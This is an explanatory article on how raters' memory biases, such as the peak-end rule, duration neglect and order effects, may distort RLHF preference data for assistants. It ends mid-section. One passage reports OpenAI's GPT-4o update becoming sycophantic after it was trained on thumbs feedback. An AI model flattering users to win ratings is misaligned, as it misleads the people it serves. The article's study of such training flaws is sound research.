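# How memory biases in human raters distort preference data for training assistants

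## How human ratings train an assistant, and where memory comes in

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini behave as they do partly because of how people rated their answers. Developers collect large numbers of these ratings, as choices between two answers, thumbs up or down, scores and survey replies, and then train the assistant to produce more of what people rated well. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the recorded judgements are called preference data. A rater is anyone whose judgement is included in those data, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.

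Some raters judge text that is in front of them, while others judge a conversation from memory, a minute or a week after it ended. Psychologists have found that people who look back on an experience tend to give extra weight to its most intense moment and its last one (the peak-end rule). If people remember conversations with an assistant in the same way, the preference data will give those moments extra weight, and the assistant trained on it may do the same. This is uncertain because the psychologists studied experiences such as short films and medical procedures, and there is limited evidence from conversations with assistants.

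### Three steps from opinion to behaviour

After its initial training on a huge body of text, a language model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only the initial training, gave the right name followed by a string of unrelated facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training that included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gave the name and the dates of the presidency and stopped. RLHF normally starts from a model that can already follow a request and adds three steps.

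Developers begin by collecting human judgements. The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which researchers trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Contractors could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare, and the researchers dropped the pairs judged impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. For an assistant, raters compare two replies to the same request instead of two clips.

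Next, developers fit a reward model to the judgements. A reward model takes a reply and returns a number, its score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. To fit the reward model, a computer adjusts it until its probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters picked A over B about 73 times in 100, the two scores end up about 1 apart.

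The last step is training the assistant itself. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters never look at most of these replies, which saves human work. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. But this also makes errors in the ratings matter a great deal, because scores fitted to those ratings replace the raters' judgment on every reply they don't see.

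RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Developers also reward correctness directly where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. According to Lambert, RLHF contributes mainly to style and to preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers still use human judgements, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for that model's later training, and Google also lists such data for Gemma 4.

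### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry model has no term for the rater. It treats each choice as a noisy measurement of a fixed quantity, the probability that people prefer A to B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain when this is harmless. If raters err independently and in no particular direction, their errors average out as the data grow, but errors in the same direction do not. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which covers only the harmless kind of error.

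In the pair above, A should win 73 times in 100. If a shared habit of memory raises that to 80, the fitted gap between the scores grows from 1 to about 1.4. Adding a thousand raters with the same habit would only make the estimate of 1.4 more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stress among annotators biases their ratings, but they provide no measurements. Their reasoning would apply at least as well to a way of remembering that most people share, though their paper neither makes nor tests that inference about assistants.

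Christiano and colleagues also made an assumption about time. They scored a clip by adding up the predicted reward at every moment in it, with equal weight. They note in a footnote that this could be read as treating the human as indifferent to when things happen, and that other choices would also be reasonable. The assumption hardly matters for a two-second clip. But in a conversation of forty turns (a turn being one message from the user and the assistant's reply), it means that the third turn counts for as much as the fortieth, which is a strong claim about people. A turn weight is how much the quality of a given turn counts in a rater's judgement of the whole conversation, and researchers should measure whether turn weights are equal instead of assuming it.

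### Kinds of feedback, from least memory to most

Comparing two short replies side by side relies least on memory, because the rater can reread both before choosing. ChatGPT has shown users pairs of answers, and so does Arena, a public site for comparing models, which adds a button for a tie. Anthropic's early research used an eight-step scale from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, though the researchers reduced each rating to a plain choice before fitting the reward model. In conversations of several turns, however, developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*. The two replies may then be short and fully visible while the twenty turns they respond to are further up the page.

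Rating a reply with a thumb up or down while it is still on screen relies a little more on memory. The rater can reread the reply but has no other reply to compare it with, so their idea of a good answer has to come from past experience. These ratings are used in training widely used assistants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs up and down as a reward signal. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI attributed this to several changes in combination and thought that user feedback had probably amplified it. The episode concerns users' preference for agreement and is not evidence about memory.

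Comparing two long conversations is much harder than comparing two single replies, but there is a good reason to do it. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) point out that the worth of a turn often depends on what follows. When a user's request is vague, a clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer but lead to a far better result two turns later. A rater who judges each turn as it comes can't know that, so they ask raters for a single preference between two complete conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes several other methods that extend preference training from single replies to whole conversations.

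Comparing whole conversations adds foresight but may strain a human rater's memory, because the rater would have to keep one long conversation in mind while reading another. Lang and colleagues' results don't show whether this happens. In their main experiment, a language model generated dialogues in which a simulated teacher guided a simulated student through a topic, and the preferences came from AI judgements against written criteria for effective learning.

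When people score a conversation after it ends, they have no second conversation to compare it with, and often they don't have the text in front of them either. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" A session can contain hours of work, and few people will scroll back through it to answer. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the survey is a simple satisfaction metric and Anthropic does not train its models on the responses, so it is an example of the format but not of preference data. Paid annotators have used the format too. The early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces let them rate the conversation overall as well as choose between replies.

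Surveys sent days or weeks later rely most on memory, because respondents can no longer see the text and their memory of it is no longer fresh. Developers still have a reason to want such answers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (statement reproduced in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Asking people later is an obvious response, but it makes the feedback depend more on memory. In December 2025, Anthropic interviewed users and said it would use their responses for research and to improve its models and services. That purpose could include training, but it doesn't establish that the answers became a reward signal.

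This order reflects how much opportunity memory has to affect each kind of rating, but how much raters actually rely on memory also depends on how they work. An annotator who rereads both long transcripts relies on memory less than a user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after skimming the first line of a reply.

### When a remembered judgement is a distorted one

A momentary rating reports how an experience is going while it happens, and a retrospective rating judges it from memory after it ends. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) made this distinction for pleasure and pain, calling the two "instant utility" and "remembered utility". They added a third quantity, "total utility", which nobody reports directly. Researchers calculate it by collecting momentary reports throughout an experience and summing them over time, with every instant weighted equally, and memory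 is in error where it differs from that sum.

The two kinds of rating do come apart in ordinary life. The participants in *Memorable meals* rated their happiness with what they were eating, as they ate it, over eight days, and the average was 80.4. Looking back just after the study they put it at 75.4, and four weeks later at 79.3. (The drop did not simply grow with time, which should discourage anyone from picturing memory as a slow leak.)

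There are two reasons not to adopt total utility as the standard for assistants and call every departure from it a bias. One is that people may not be trying to report a sum or an average. A person asked "how was it?" can reasonably answer about the best part. Leertouwer, Schuurman and Vermunt (2022), in *Are Retrospective Assessments Means of People's Experiences?*, reanalysed data from 92 students who had reported their emotions three times a day for two weeks and then looked back on the whole period. For about half of them (46 for positive emotions, 56 for negative), the retrospective rating was statistically compatible with a plain average of the momentary ones. This does not show that those students averaged, but others clearly did something else, and the question had not specified which summary to give.

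The other reason is that a conversation with an assistant usually has a purpose. Kahneman and colleagues limited their theory to cases where someone has already decided that the quality of the experience is what matters, but a user who wants a working spreadsheet may not care whether each minute of the conversation was pleasant. Lang and colleagues' point about asking the user a question back also applies here. Momentary ratings can be wrong because the user didn't yet know where the conversation was heading.

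For working purposes, a distortion is better defined as a systematic gap between the judgement in the data and the judgement the same rater would give with the whole interaction in view. Suppose an assistant takes twenty turns to repair a formula, gets it right on the last one, and receives top marks. If the user would reread the transcript and still say that the result was what counted, the heavy weight on the ending is the user's preference, and a reward model ought to learn it. But the user might instead notice that the assistant had introduced the error in the second turn, and mark it down for the wasted hour. The top marks would then be a distortion if such gaps recur in the same direction across many ratings, and noise if they reflect only an occasional slip of memory.

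The definition is hard to apply because the fully informed judgement is almost never recorded. Researchers can approximate it by having the rater reread the transcript, but by then the rater knows how the conversation ends and no longer feels the irritation of the eighteenth failed attempt.

Memory biases differ from the better-known biases in preference data. A rater who likes long answers, or answers that agree with their views, will mostly still like them when the full text is visible.

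At least one large developer has named order effects as a possible problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, discusses human biases that "could influence human rater judgments". Its list begins with primacy and recency effects, meaning extra weight on what came first and on what came last, and also includes risk-aversion and the habit of agreeing with whatever one is asked. The paper supports the entry on primacy and recency with two earlier publications on human behaviour and reports no measurement of either effect in people rating an assistant. It has more evidence on length, because other researchers had documented reward models that favour longer replies, but it leaves open whether the raters like length or the reward model has picked up an accidental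 correlation. For primacy and recency, the paper offers an informed opinion that the effects are plausible, without estimating their size or indicating which kinds of feedback they would affect.

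## The peak-end rule and duration neglect

The peak-end rule is the tendency to give extra weight to the most intense moment and the last one when judging a past experience. Duration neglect is the related finding that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it afterwards. Psychologists first tested both on films and pain, and later on music, meals, holidays and mental arithmetic. None of these studies involved an AI assistant, so applying their findings to raters is an inference.

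Duration neglect has held up well. The evidence that peaks and endings outweigh everything in between is weaker than the peak-end rule's fame suggests, because a simple average of all the moments often predicts people's judgements about as well as the rule does.

### Snapshots instead of a film

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, favoured the view that memory keeps a few snapshots of an experience rather than a film of it. With a film, people could replay the experience and add up its good and bad moments, each counting for as long as it lasted. With only snapshots, people can only average them, and the experience's length has no effect because no snapshot contains it. Fredrickson and Kahneman modelled a retrospective rating as a weighted average of momentary ratings. The weights add up to 1 however long the experience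 lasts, and a few moments get large weights while most get none.

The simplest version splits the weight between two moments:

retrospective rating = (peak + end) / 2

Alternatives to the peak-end rule include the plain average of all the momentary ratings and their sum, the "total utility" that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin treated as the standard for an accurate memory. In a conversation of forty turns, the average gives every turn a weight of 1/40. The peak-end rule gives half the weight to the most intense turn, half to the last, and none to the other 38.

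An early study by Varey and Kahneman, which Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, shows how the three rules differ. Participants read discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as loud drilling. One series was 2-5-8, and another was 2-5-8-4, which is the same experience with five milder minutes added.

| Rule | Discomfort for 2-5-8 | Discomfort for 2-5-8-4 |
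|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 |
| Plain average | 5 | 4.75 |
| Peak-end rule | 8 | 6 |

Participants judged the longer series less unpleasant, so they weren't adding up the numbers in each series. A plain average would also predict this direction, but only a slight difference. Across all the series in the study, the peak-end rule accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and length accounted for another 3%. However, participants were judging a row of numbers about somebody else and didn't have to remember anything.

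### Which moment is the peak?

In their film study, Fredrickson and Kahneman defined the peak as the most extreme rating a viewer gave at any point. This definition was unambiguous because they used only clips that every viewer in a pilot test had found consistently pleasant or consistently unpleasant. Most conversations with an assistant have both pleasant and unpleasant moments, so their peak can be ambiguous.

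Suppose a user's feelings run from −5 to +5. They reach +3 when the assistant finds a bug, fall to −4 when it overwrites a file, and end at +1. If the peak is the best moment, the rule predicts a mildly positive rating of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If the peak is the moment furthest from neutral, the rule predicts a negative rating of (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5. The second definition also makes the prediction jump. If overwriting the file had lowered the user's feelings only to −2.9, the bug fix would have been the peak and the predicted rating would have been 2.

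Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, avoid the problem by treating the most positive and most negative moments, which they call the peak and the trough, as separate predictors. That seems the sensible choice for conversations, but it loses the simplicity of the formula because someone has to find out how much each predictor counts. Some other papers use "trough" to mean the least intense moment, whether good or bad.

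### The founding experiments

In the film study, 32 Berkeley students watched plotless clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some horrible (a medical film of an amputation). Each clip had a version of about half a minute and another roughly three times as long, and each student saw only one of the two. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt. As soon as a clip ended, they marked on a 100-point line how much pleasure or discomfort it had given them overall.

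Tripling the length raised the average rating of the pleasant clips only from 50 to 53, well within what chance could produce. Two of them, showing a puppy and breaking waves, got lower ratings in the long version, although viewers had kept enjoying them almost to the end. For the aversive clips, rated discomfort rose from 55 to 65. But the students had also felt worse as those clips went on, and once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for peak and final discomfort, length had essentially no remaining effect (a partial correlation of −0.02). The students did notice that the long versions lasted longer, estimating them on average at twice the length of the short ones.

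The peak and end together correlated with the overall rating at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for aversive ones. These correlations are consistent with the rule, but the design could not separate it from its main rival. In the aversive clips, peak and end correlated with each other at 0.91, and the end added almost no predictive power beyond the peak. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the plain average of each viewer's slider ratings, found that it added no new information, and set it aside. Clips in which feelings change little can show that length hardly matters, but not that people ignore the middle, because the middle feels much like the rest.

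In a second study, 96 other students watched the same clips and ranked them at the end of the session. Half knew in advance that they would rank the clips. Among these students, length correlated with the ranking of aversive clips at 0.24, compared with 0.12 among the other half. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, it would suggest that paid annotators, who know that a rating is coming, neglect duration somewhat less than users who get an unexpected survey.

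In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the men held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and kept it there for another 30 while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but for most of the men they hurt less. When the men had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one. In a replication where participants didn't rate their pain during the trials, 24 of 37 did the same, so reporting pain as it happened doesn't explain the result.

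This choice violates dominance, the principle that nobody should pass over an option that is at least as good in every respect and better in one. The first 60 seconds of the two trials were the same, and the men reported nearly the same discomfort at the 60-second mark, averaging 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one on a scale up to 14. The long trial then added another 30 seconds of pain, so anyone who wanted to suffer less should have picked the short one. This argument is much harder to dispute than a complaint that people give duration too little weight, because it does not depend on any view about how to trade intensity against duration.

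Kahneman and colleagues found nothing in the men's comments to suggest that they valued a gentler ending for its own sake. They also doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water, though they did not test this. Men who felt more relief were more likely to choose the long trial. Of the 21 men whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half-minute, 17 chose it, while the 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly.

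The experiment rules out the possibility that people chose by adding up the discomfort in each trial, because the longer trial had the larger total. It is often taken as proof of the peak-end rule, but adding 30 milder seconds to 60 worse ones also lowers the average discomfort, so someone who judged each trial by its average would have chosen the longer one too.

The dominance argument applies only partly to assistants. Unlike an extra half-minute in cold water, extra turns in a conversation often produce something the user wanted, and in those cases preferring the longer conversation is not a mistake. A true parallel would be two conversations with the same opening and final result, one of which has several tiresome turns added before it ends.

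### Pain in the clinic

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, looked for the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, or lithotripsy, which breaks up stones inside the body. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later judged the total pain. Their judgements tracked the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as worse, although the colonoscopies ran from 4 to 69 minutes in an early account of the work covering 101 of them. Average pain still improved the prediction a little, as Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mental effort and discomfort*.

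These were correlations among patients whose procedures differed in many ways. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore ran a trial with 682 outpatients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. When patients ranked it among eight unpleasant experiences, with eight as the worst, its average rank was 4.1 in this group and 4.6 in the other.

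They were also slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy over the following years, with an odds ratio of 1.41. About half of all patients returned, so the difference was eight or nine percentage points. A change in the last few minutes can therefore affect a memory and a later decision. The effects were modest, however, and the added minutes lowered average pain as well as final pain, which leaves the same ambiguity as in the cold-water experiment.

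### What the studies add up to

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from this literature. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.581 with the retrospective rating (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), so it accounts for about a third of the variation in how people rate an experience afterwards (r² ≈ 0.34). Duration had essentially no effect.

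The peak-end score had a larger effect than the beginning of the experience, its least intense part, its trend (whether things were getting better or worse) and its variability. Its effect was comparable to that of the plain average. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, adds that the peak had a larger effect than the end in the same meta-analysis.

For preference data, the peak-end rule's tie with the average matters more than the headline correlation. If raters judge a conversation by its peak and final turns, a developer who weights all turns equally will badly misread their judgments. If raters average over the turns, equal weighting is roughly correct, and the main error to avoid is summing the turns' scores, which would credit a conversation just for being longer.

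### Why the average is so hard to beat

Peak, end and average are difficult to separate because the average includes the other two. If quality varies independently from turn to turn in a four-turn conversation, the quality of the last turn will correlate with the average at 1/√4, or 0.5, even without any effect of memory. With 25 turns the figure is 0.2. The correlation is usually higher in real experiences, because neighbouring moments resemble each other and a good experience tends to be good throughout.

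*How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier, 2014) shows how hard it is to tell whether people's later ratings follow the peak-end rule or the average of the whole experience. Its 54 participants moved a slider while listening to eleven songs, then heard a short excerpt of each and rated how intense their emotions had been during the whole song. The later rating correlated at 0.805 with the average of the slider ratings and at 0.784 with the peak-end score. But the average and the peak-end score correlated with each other at 0.897, so they shared about 80% of their variation, leaving only a fifth to distinguish which one the listeners had followed.

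Schäfer and colleagues then put the average and the peak-end score into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. The average had a weight of 0.59 and the peak-end score had a weight of 0.26. This suggests that listeners averaged, with some extra weight on the peak and the end. The ratings measured how intense the emotion was, not how pleasant, but the result is a useful corrective to studies that report only the peak-end correlation.

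Correlations are also harder to interpret when each participant rates only one experience. Some people rate generously on any scale, so their ratings of the best moment, the ending, the average and the whole will all be high, which raises every correlation. Schäfer and colleagues could allow for such habits because each person rated many songs, but a developer who has only one conversation from each user cannot.

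### Evidence against the rule

In *Questioning the end effect*, Tully and Meyvis (2016) challenge the end half of the peak-end rule, arguing that endings are not inherently over-weighted in retrospective evaluations. An ending may still count for reasons other than its position. It often reveals how things turned out, and in many experiments it is also where the experimenter put the easy or difficult part. Hsu and colleagues suggest that this placement may explain why their findings differ from those of Tully and Meyvis.

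An older experiment by Fredrickson, which she and Kahneman summarise, supports the idea that the meaning of an ending matters. Pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions and then gave their impression of the relationship. Some believed that they would not talk again, and their impressions closely matched how they had felt in the last session. The match disappeared for those who expected to continue on another day, although the last session was just as recent. Fredrickson's (2000) review, *Extracting Meaning From Past Affective Experiences*, described the evidence for the rule as robust but qualified, and proposed that moments dominate a judgement when people learn something about themselves from them. A user who can reopen a chat may be more like the strangers who expected to meet again. If so, the last turn before a rating would carry less weight than the rule implies, though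 none of these studies tested that.

The evidence that average experience predicts people's judgments better than the peak and end is clearest for whole days. Miron-Shatz (2009) used the day reconstruction method, in which people divide a recent day into episodes and say how they felt in each. In three national samples, the best predictor of how people judged the day was the average over its episodes, weighted by how long each lasted. People largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks mattered mainly when they compared one day with another. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) review this study in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* and report a similar result for holidays of 2 to 16 days. For meals, they cite clear duration neglect with hardly any effect of peak or end. Evidence for duration neglect is therefore not automatically evidence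 for the peak-end rule.

Strijbosch and colleagues studied an experience with both good and bad moments. Forty students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes in the role of an android. Two scientists joyfully bring the android to life, but one then kills the other and unplugs the android. The students retold the story, rated how positive or negative they had felt overall, and then rated each part of their retelling, which had about eleven parts on average.

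Immediately after the film, the best moment explained 41.9% of the variation in overall ratings and the average explained 29.3%. Neither the worst moment nor the ending reliably predicted the ratings, even though most viewers found the ending unpleasant. About a week later, the average explained 46.2%, compared with 24.2% for the best moment and 29.1% for the best moment and the ending combined.

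Strijbosch and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule does not extend to complex experiences. Their data support this more strongly for endings than for peaks, since the best moment was the strongest predictor in the immediate ratings. The sample was also small, and the students rated the separate parts only after giving an overall rating. Someone who has just called a film fairly pleasant may adjust their ratings of the parts to match, which would make the average seem a better predictor of the overall rating than it is.

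### Mental work and a learning app

Using an assistant is a kind of work, so the task Hsu and colleagues studied is closer to it than watching a film or undergoing a medical procedure. They had 401 participants add numbers under time pressure in five to nine blocks and rate their effort and discomfort after each block. The hard and easy blocks were always in the middle, so the most demanding moment never came at the beginning or the end. A few minutes after finishing, participants looked back on the whole task.

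Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.84 with the peak, 0.76 with the end, 0.86 with the average and −0.03 with the number of blocks. Peak and end together explained 73% of the variation, with the peak counting for well over twice as much as the end (standardised weights of 0.65 and 0.24). Adding the average to peak and end raised the explained share by 3.8 percentage points, and adding peak and end to the average raised it by 2.4. The average therefore held a little information that peak and end lacked, and vice versa.

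Hsu and colleagues also asked whether participants would do another such task. Discomfort at the end predicted the answer, but peak and end together explained only 5% of the variation. Perceived performance explained a further 8%, and actual performance explained almost nothing. This may be the most relevant result for assistants. A user who feels that a session was productive could rate it well whether or not the code works, which is a bias largely separate from the peak-end rule.

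The beginning of an experience can also affect how people judge it, although the standard peak-end formula has no term for it. Hsu and colleagues describe experiments by Finn and Miele in which people preferred mathematics tests with the easier items at the start or the end to tests with them in the middle.

*The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (Xie and Li, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary software use. Xie and Li gave 32 students either four or eight English words to learn in a commercial Chinese vocabulary app. The longer and shorter tasks took an average of 115 and 61 seconds, but their overall ratings were similar, at 6.69 and 7.00 respectively on a nine-point scale. Those ratings correlated at 0.761 with the peak-end score and at only 0.314 with the average over all the pages, which is rare clear support for the rule.

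One reason for caution is that the students rated each page while watching a replay of their screen and gave the overall rating immediately afterwards, so they had just rated the final page when they judged the whole. Another is that eight words require more work than four, as well as more time. Xie and Li acknowledge this, and call their result consistent with duration neglect but not a strong test of it.

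In a second experiment with 56 students, Xie and Li added colour and cartoon characters to the page announcing that the task was complete, which they took to be the likely peak, and to the final check-in page. On a scale from −4 to 4, the average overall rating was 1.60 with neither page improved, 2.60 with only the completion page improved, 2.69 with only the check-in page improved, and 2.87 with both.

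This result shows that a cosmetic change to one page can raise people's opinion of a whole session by about a point, which should matter to anyone who collects ratings inside an app. It does not show that these pages count for more than others, because no one tested the same change on a page in the middle. If the overall rating were half peak and half end, the two improvements should have added up to about 3.7. Perhaps one cheerful page is enough to put people in a good mood. The choice of the completion page as the peak also had weak support, since only 6 of the 16 students in the longer task of the first experiment had named it as their best moment.

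### When the rule is strong and when it is weak

Li and colleagues interpret the literature as showing that the peak-end rule increasingly fits better than averaging as feelings become more intense and the experience divides more clearly into parts. Most of the best evidence for the rule comes from pain and other unpleasant experiences, which tend to have an obvious worst moment and a definite end. Pleasant or mixed experiences often end gradually. The rule also seems to fit less well as weeks pass after the experience.

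By these standards, a routine exchange with an assistant is a poor candidate for the peak-end rule. It is mild and mixed, with no sharp beginning or end, and an average of the whole exchange may better describe how a rater remembers it. A long session in which the assistant destroys an afternoon's work is a much better candidate. This is a guess from related evidence. Both kinds of conversation could easily end up in the same dataset.

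Duration neglect has its own limits. Fredrickson and Kahneman think people know how long an experience lasted but don't consider it when they judge the experience. Drawing their attention to time can make them count it again. Kahneman and colleagues also expected length to matter when an experience runs far longer or shorter than people had anticipated. Users who wait twenty minutes for a job they thought would take one minute will probably remember the wait.

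The outcome can also override the effect of earlier moments on the final judgement. In Carmon and Kahneman's study of simulated queues, people who joined an unusually short line felt hopeful for quite a while, even when it moved slowly. Once they gave up hope of a short wait, their mood worsened sharply, and their final judgement reflected only the disappointment. Conversations in which an assistant seems close to a solution for an hour and then fails follow a similar pattern.

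Finally, the question raters are asked affects which part of a session counts most. Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely, cited by Hsu and colleagues, argue that judgements of how an experience felt depend more on its ending, while judgements of what can be learned from it depend more on its beginning. Asking users how a session went is closer to the first kind, and asking whether the assistant is competent is closer to the second. Two developers who each asked one of these questions could therefore find opposite order effects, even with the same users and the same conversations.

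## Why recent and striking moments count for more

The peak-end rule describes which moments get extra weight in a judgement but doesn't explain why. Later moments might count for more because people forget earlier ones or keep revising a single impression as they go. Striking moments might also attract attention and be easy to recall, whenever they occurred. Both processes could operate in the same rater. The evidence again comes from outside AI, from studies using word lists, mock trials, gambling games and picture ratings.

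### Forgetting

People who hear a list of words and then recall as many as they can, in any order, do best on the last few words, next best on the first few and worst on the middle. Psychologists call this U-shaped graph the serial-position curve. Glanzer and Cunitz showed in 1966 that 30 seconds of counting before recall removes the advantage of the last words but not that of the first. The usual explanation is that the last words are still in short-term memory, while the first ones were rehearsed more and reached long-term memory. If raters judged a conversation by what they could recall of it, spending half a minute on an email before answering a survey might reduce the last turn's influence on their ratings.

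Miller and Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion*, studied opinions instead of recall. Participants received the two sides of a lawsuit in separate blocks and then gave a judgement. When the blocks were a week apart and participants judged straight after the second, their opinions leaned towards the side presented last. When the blocks came back to back and participants judged a week later, their opinions leaned towards the side presented first. With no delays, or with a week's delay at both points, neither side had a clear advantage.

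The explanation depends on people forgetting quickly at first and slowly afterwards. Suppose a message keeps 30% of its force after one week and 25% after two (invented figures). If the messages are a week apart, the first is at 30% when the second is at 100%, which strongly favours the second. A week later, they are at 25% and 30%. Miller and Campbell also assumed that the first message has a small lasting advantage, which can cancel this difference. If the messages come back to back, they fade together, so after a week only the first one's advantage remains.

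By this reasoning, a ten-minute chat that the user rates immediately should show little recency bias, because its first and last turns are almost equally fresh. The bias is more likely in a coding project that the user returns to over several days.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, however, because people often judge without consulting their memory of the parts. *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series* (Schlottmann, 2018) describes Hastie and Park's 1986 distinction between memory-based judgements, which people work out from whatever they recall when asked, and online judgements, which they form as the information arrives. Online judgement seems to be more common in everyday life. By the end of lunch with a new colleague, for example, most people have formed an opinion of him without being asked, and they may keep it after they have forgotten everything he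 said.

### Revising an impression

The best-known account of this kind of revision is the belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992. Its updating equation is:

S(k) = S(k−1) + w(k) × [s(x(k)) − R]

S(k) is the person's opinion after the k-th piece of evidence, and S(k−1) is the opinion just before it. The term s(x(k)) is the strength of the new piece as the person sees it, w(k) is a weight between 0 and 1, and R is the reference point that the strength is compared with. If R is zero, any favourable evidence raises the opinion. If R is the current opinion, a merely decent reply lowers the opinion of a user who thought the assistant was excellent. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant in which R is the minimum strength a person will accept from an argument, so a weak argument for a claim can reduce belief in it.

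Hogarth and Einhorn explained recency by assuming that bad news lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and that good news raises a low opinion more than a high one. Suppose an opinion between 0 and 1 starts at 0.5, good news moves it 40% of the way to 1, and bad news moves it 40% of the way to 0. Good news followed by bad moves the opinion to 0.70 and then to 0.42. Bad news followed by good moves it to 0.30 and then to 0.58. The later item has more influence in both cases, but two good items give the same result in either order, so the model predicts recency only for mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency with inconsistent evidence, as predicted. The effect was larger when the items differed more in value, and it persisted after training on the task.

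People may also give too little weight to what they already believe. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants saw beads one at a time and estimated the probability that they came from a particular hidden box. After eight beads, their estimates were higher when the strongest run of evidence had come late than when it had come early. Underweighting the previous belief at every step would produce this result, because each update would further reduce the effect of the early beads.

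Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes research in which Patriot air defence officers in a simulator gave more weight to the latest information when they couldn't explain it away, and to the earliest information when they could. Similarly, a user who blames a late failure on a bad internet connection might keep a good first impression of the assistant.

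### Judging at every step or once at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that order effects would depend on when people have to answer. In short series of simple items, they expected recency when people judge after every item and primacy when people judge once at the end, because they then start from the first item and make a single adjustment for the rest. With complex items, they expected recency in both cases, since people who can't hold everything in mind would revise their judgment step by step even if nobody asked them to. In long series, they expected a pull towards primacy as attention fades.

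In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) tested the prediction for complex items with 159 people, who read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence about a criminal case. Among those who judged after every piece, the average final probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged only after each complete set showed no significant order effect. In a second study, 93 people judged after every piece in the first set but only once for the second set, and the order effect (61% against 55%) was again not significant.

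Recency therefore appeared only when people judged the later evidence piece by piece. This contradicts the prediction, although Qiao and Lagnado allow that their task may have been too simple to force step-by-step revision. Some other mock-jury studies found recency even in a single final judgement. In one, by Costabile and Klein, participants gave more guilty verdicts when the last witness supplied the critical evidence than when the first witness did.

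Schlottmann found the same contrast in 80 children aged 5 to 11. Some judged how good a child in a story had been all year from four cards, each with a gold star or a black dot, and others judged how much treasure a city held. They showed strong recency when they answered after every card, but none when they answered only at the end. If recency came simply from forgetting the early cards, it should have appeared in both cases.

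Asking users for a thumbs up or down after every reply might make an overall rating they give later depend more on the most recent replies. But this is a large extrapolation from studies that used mock trials and gold stars.

### The running average

A simple model of step-by-step revision is the running average:

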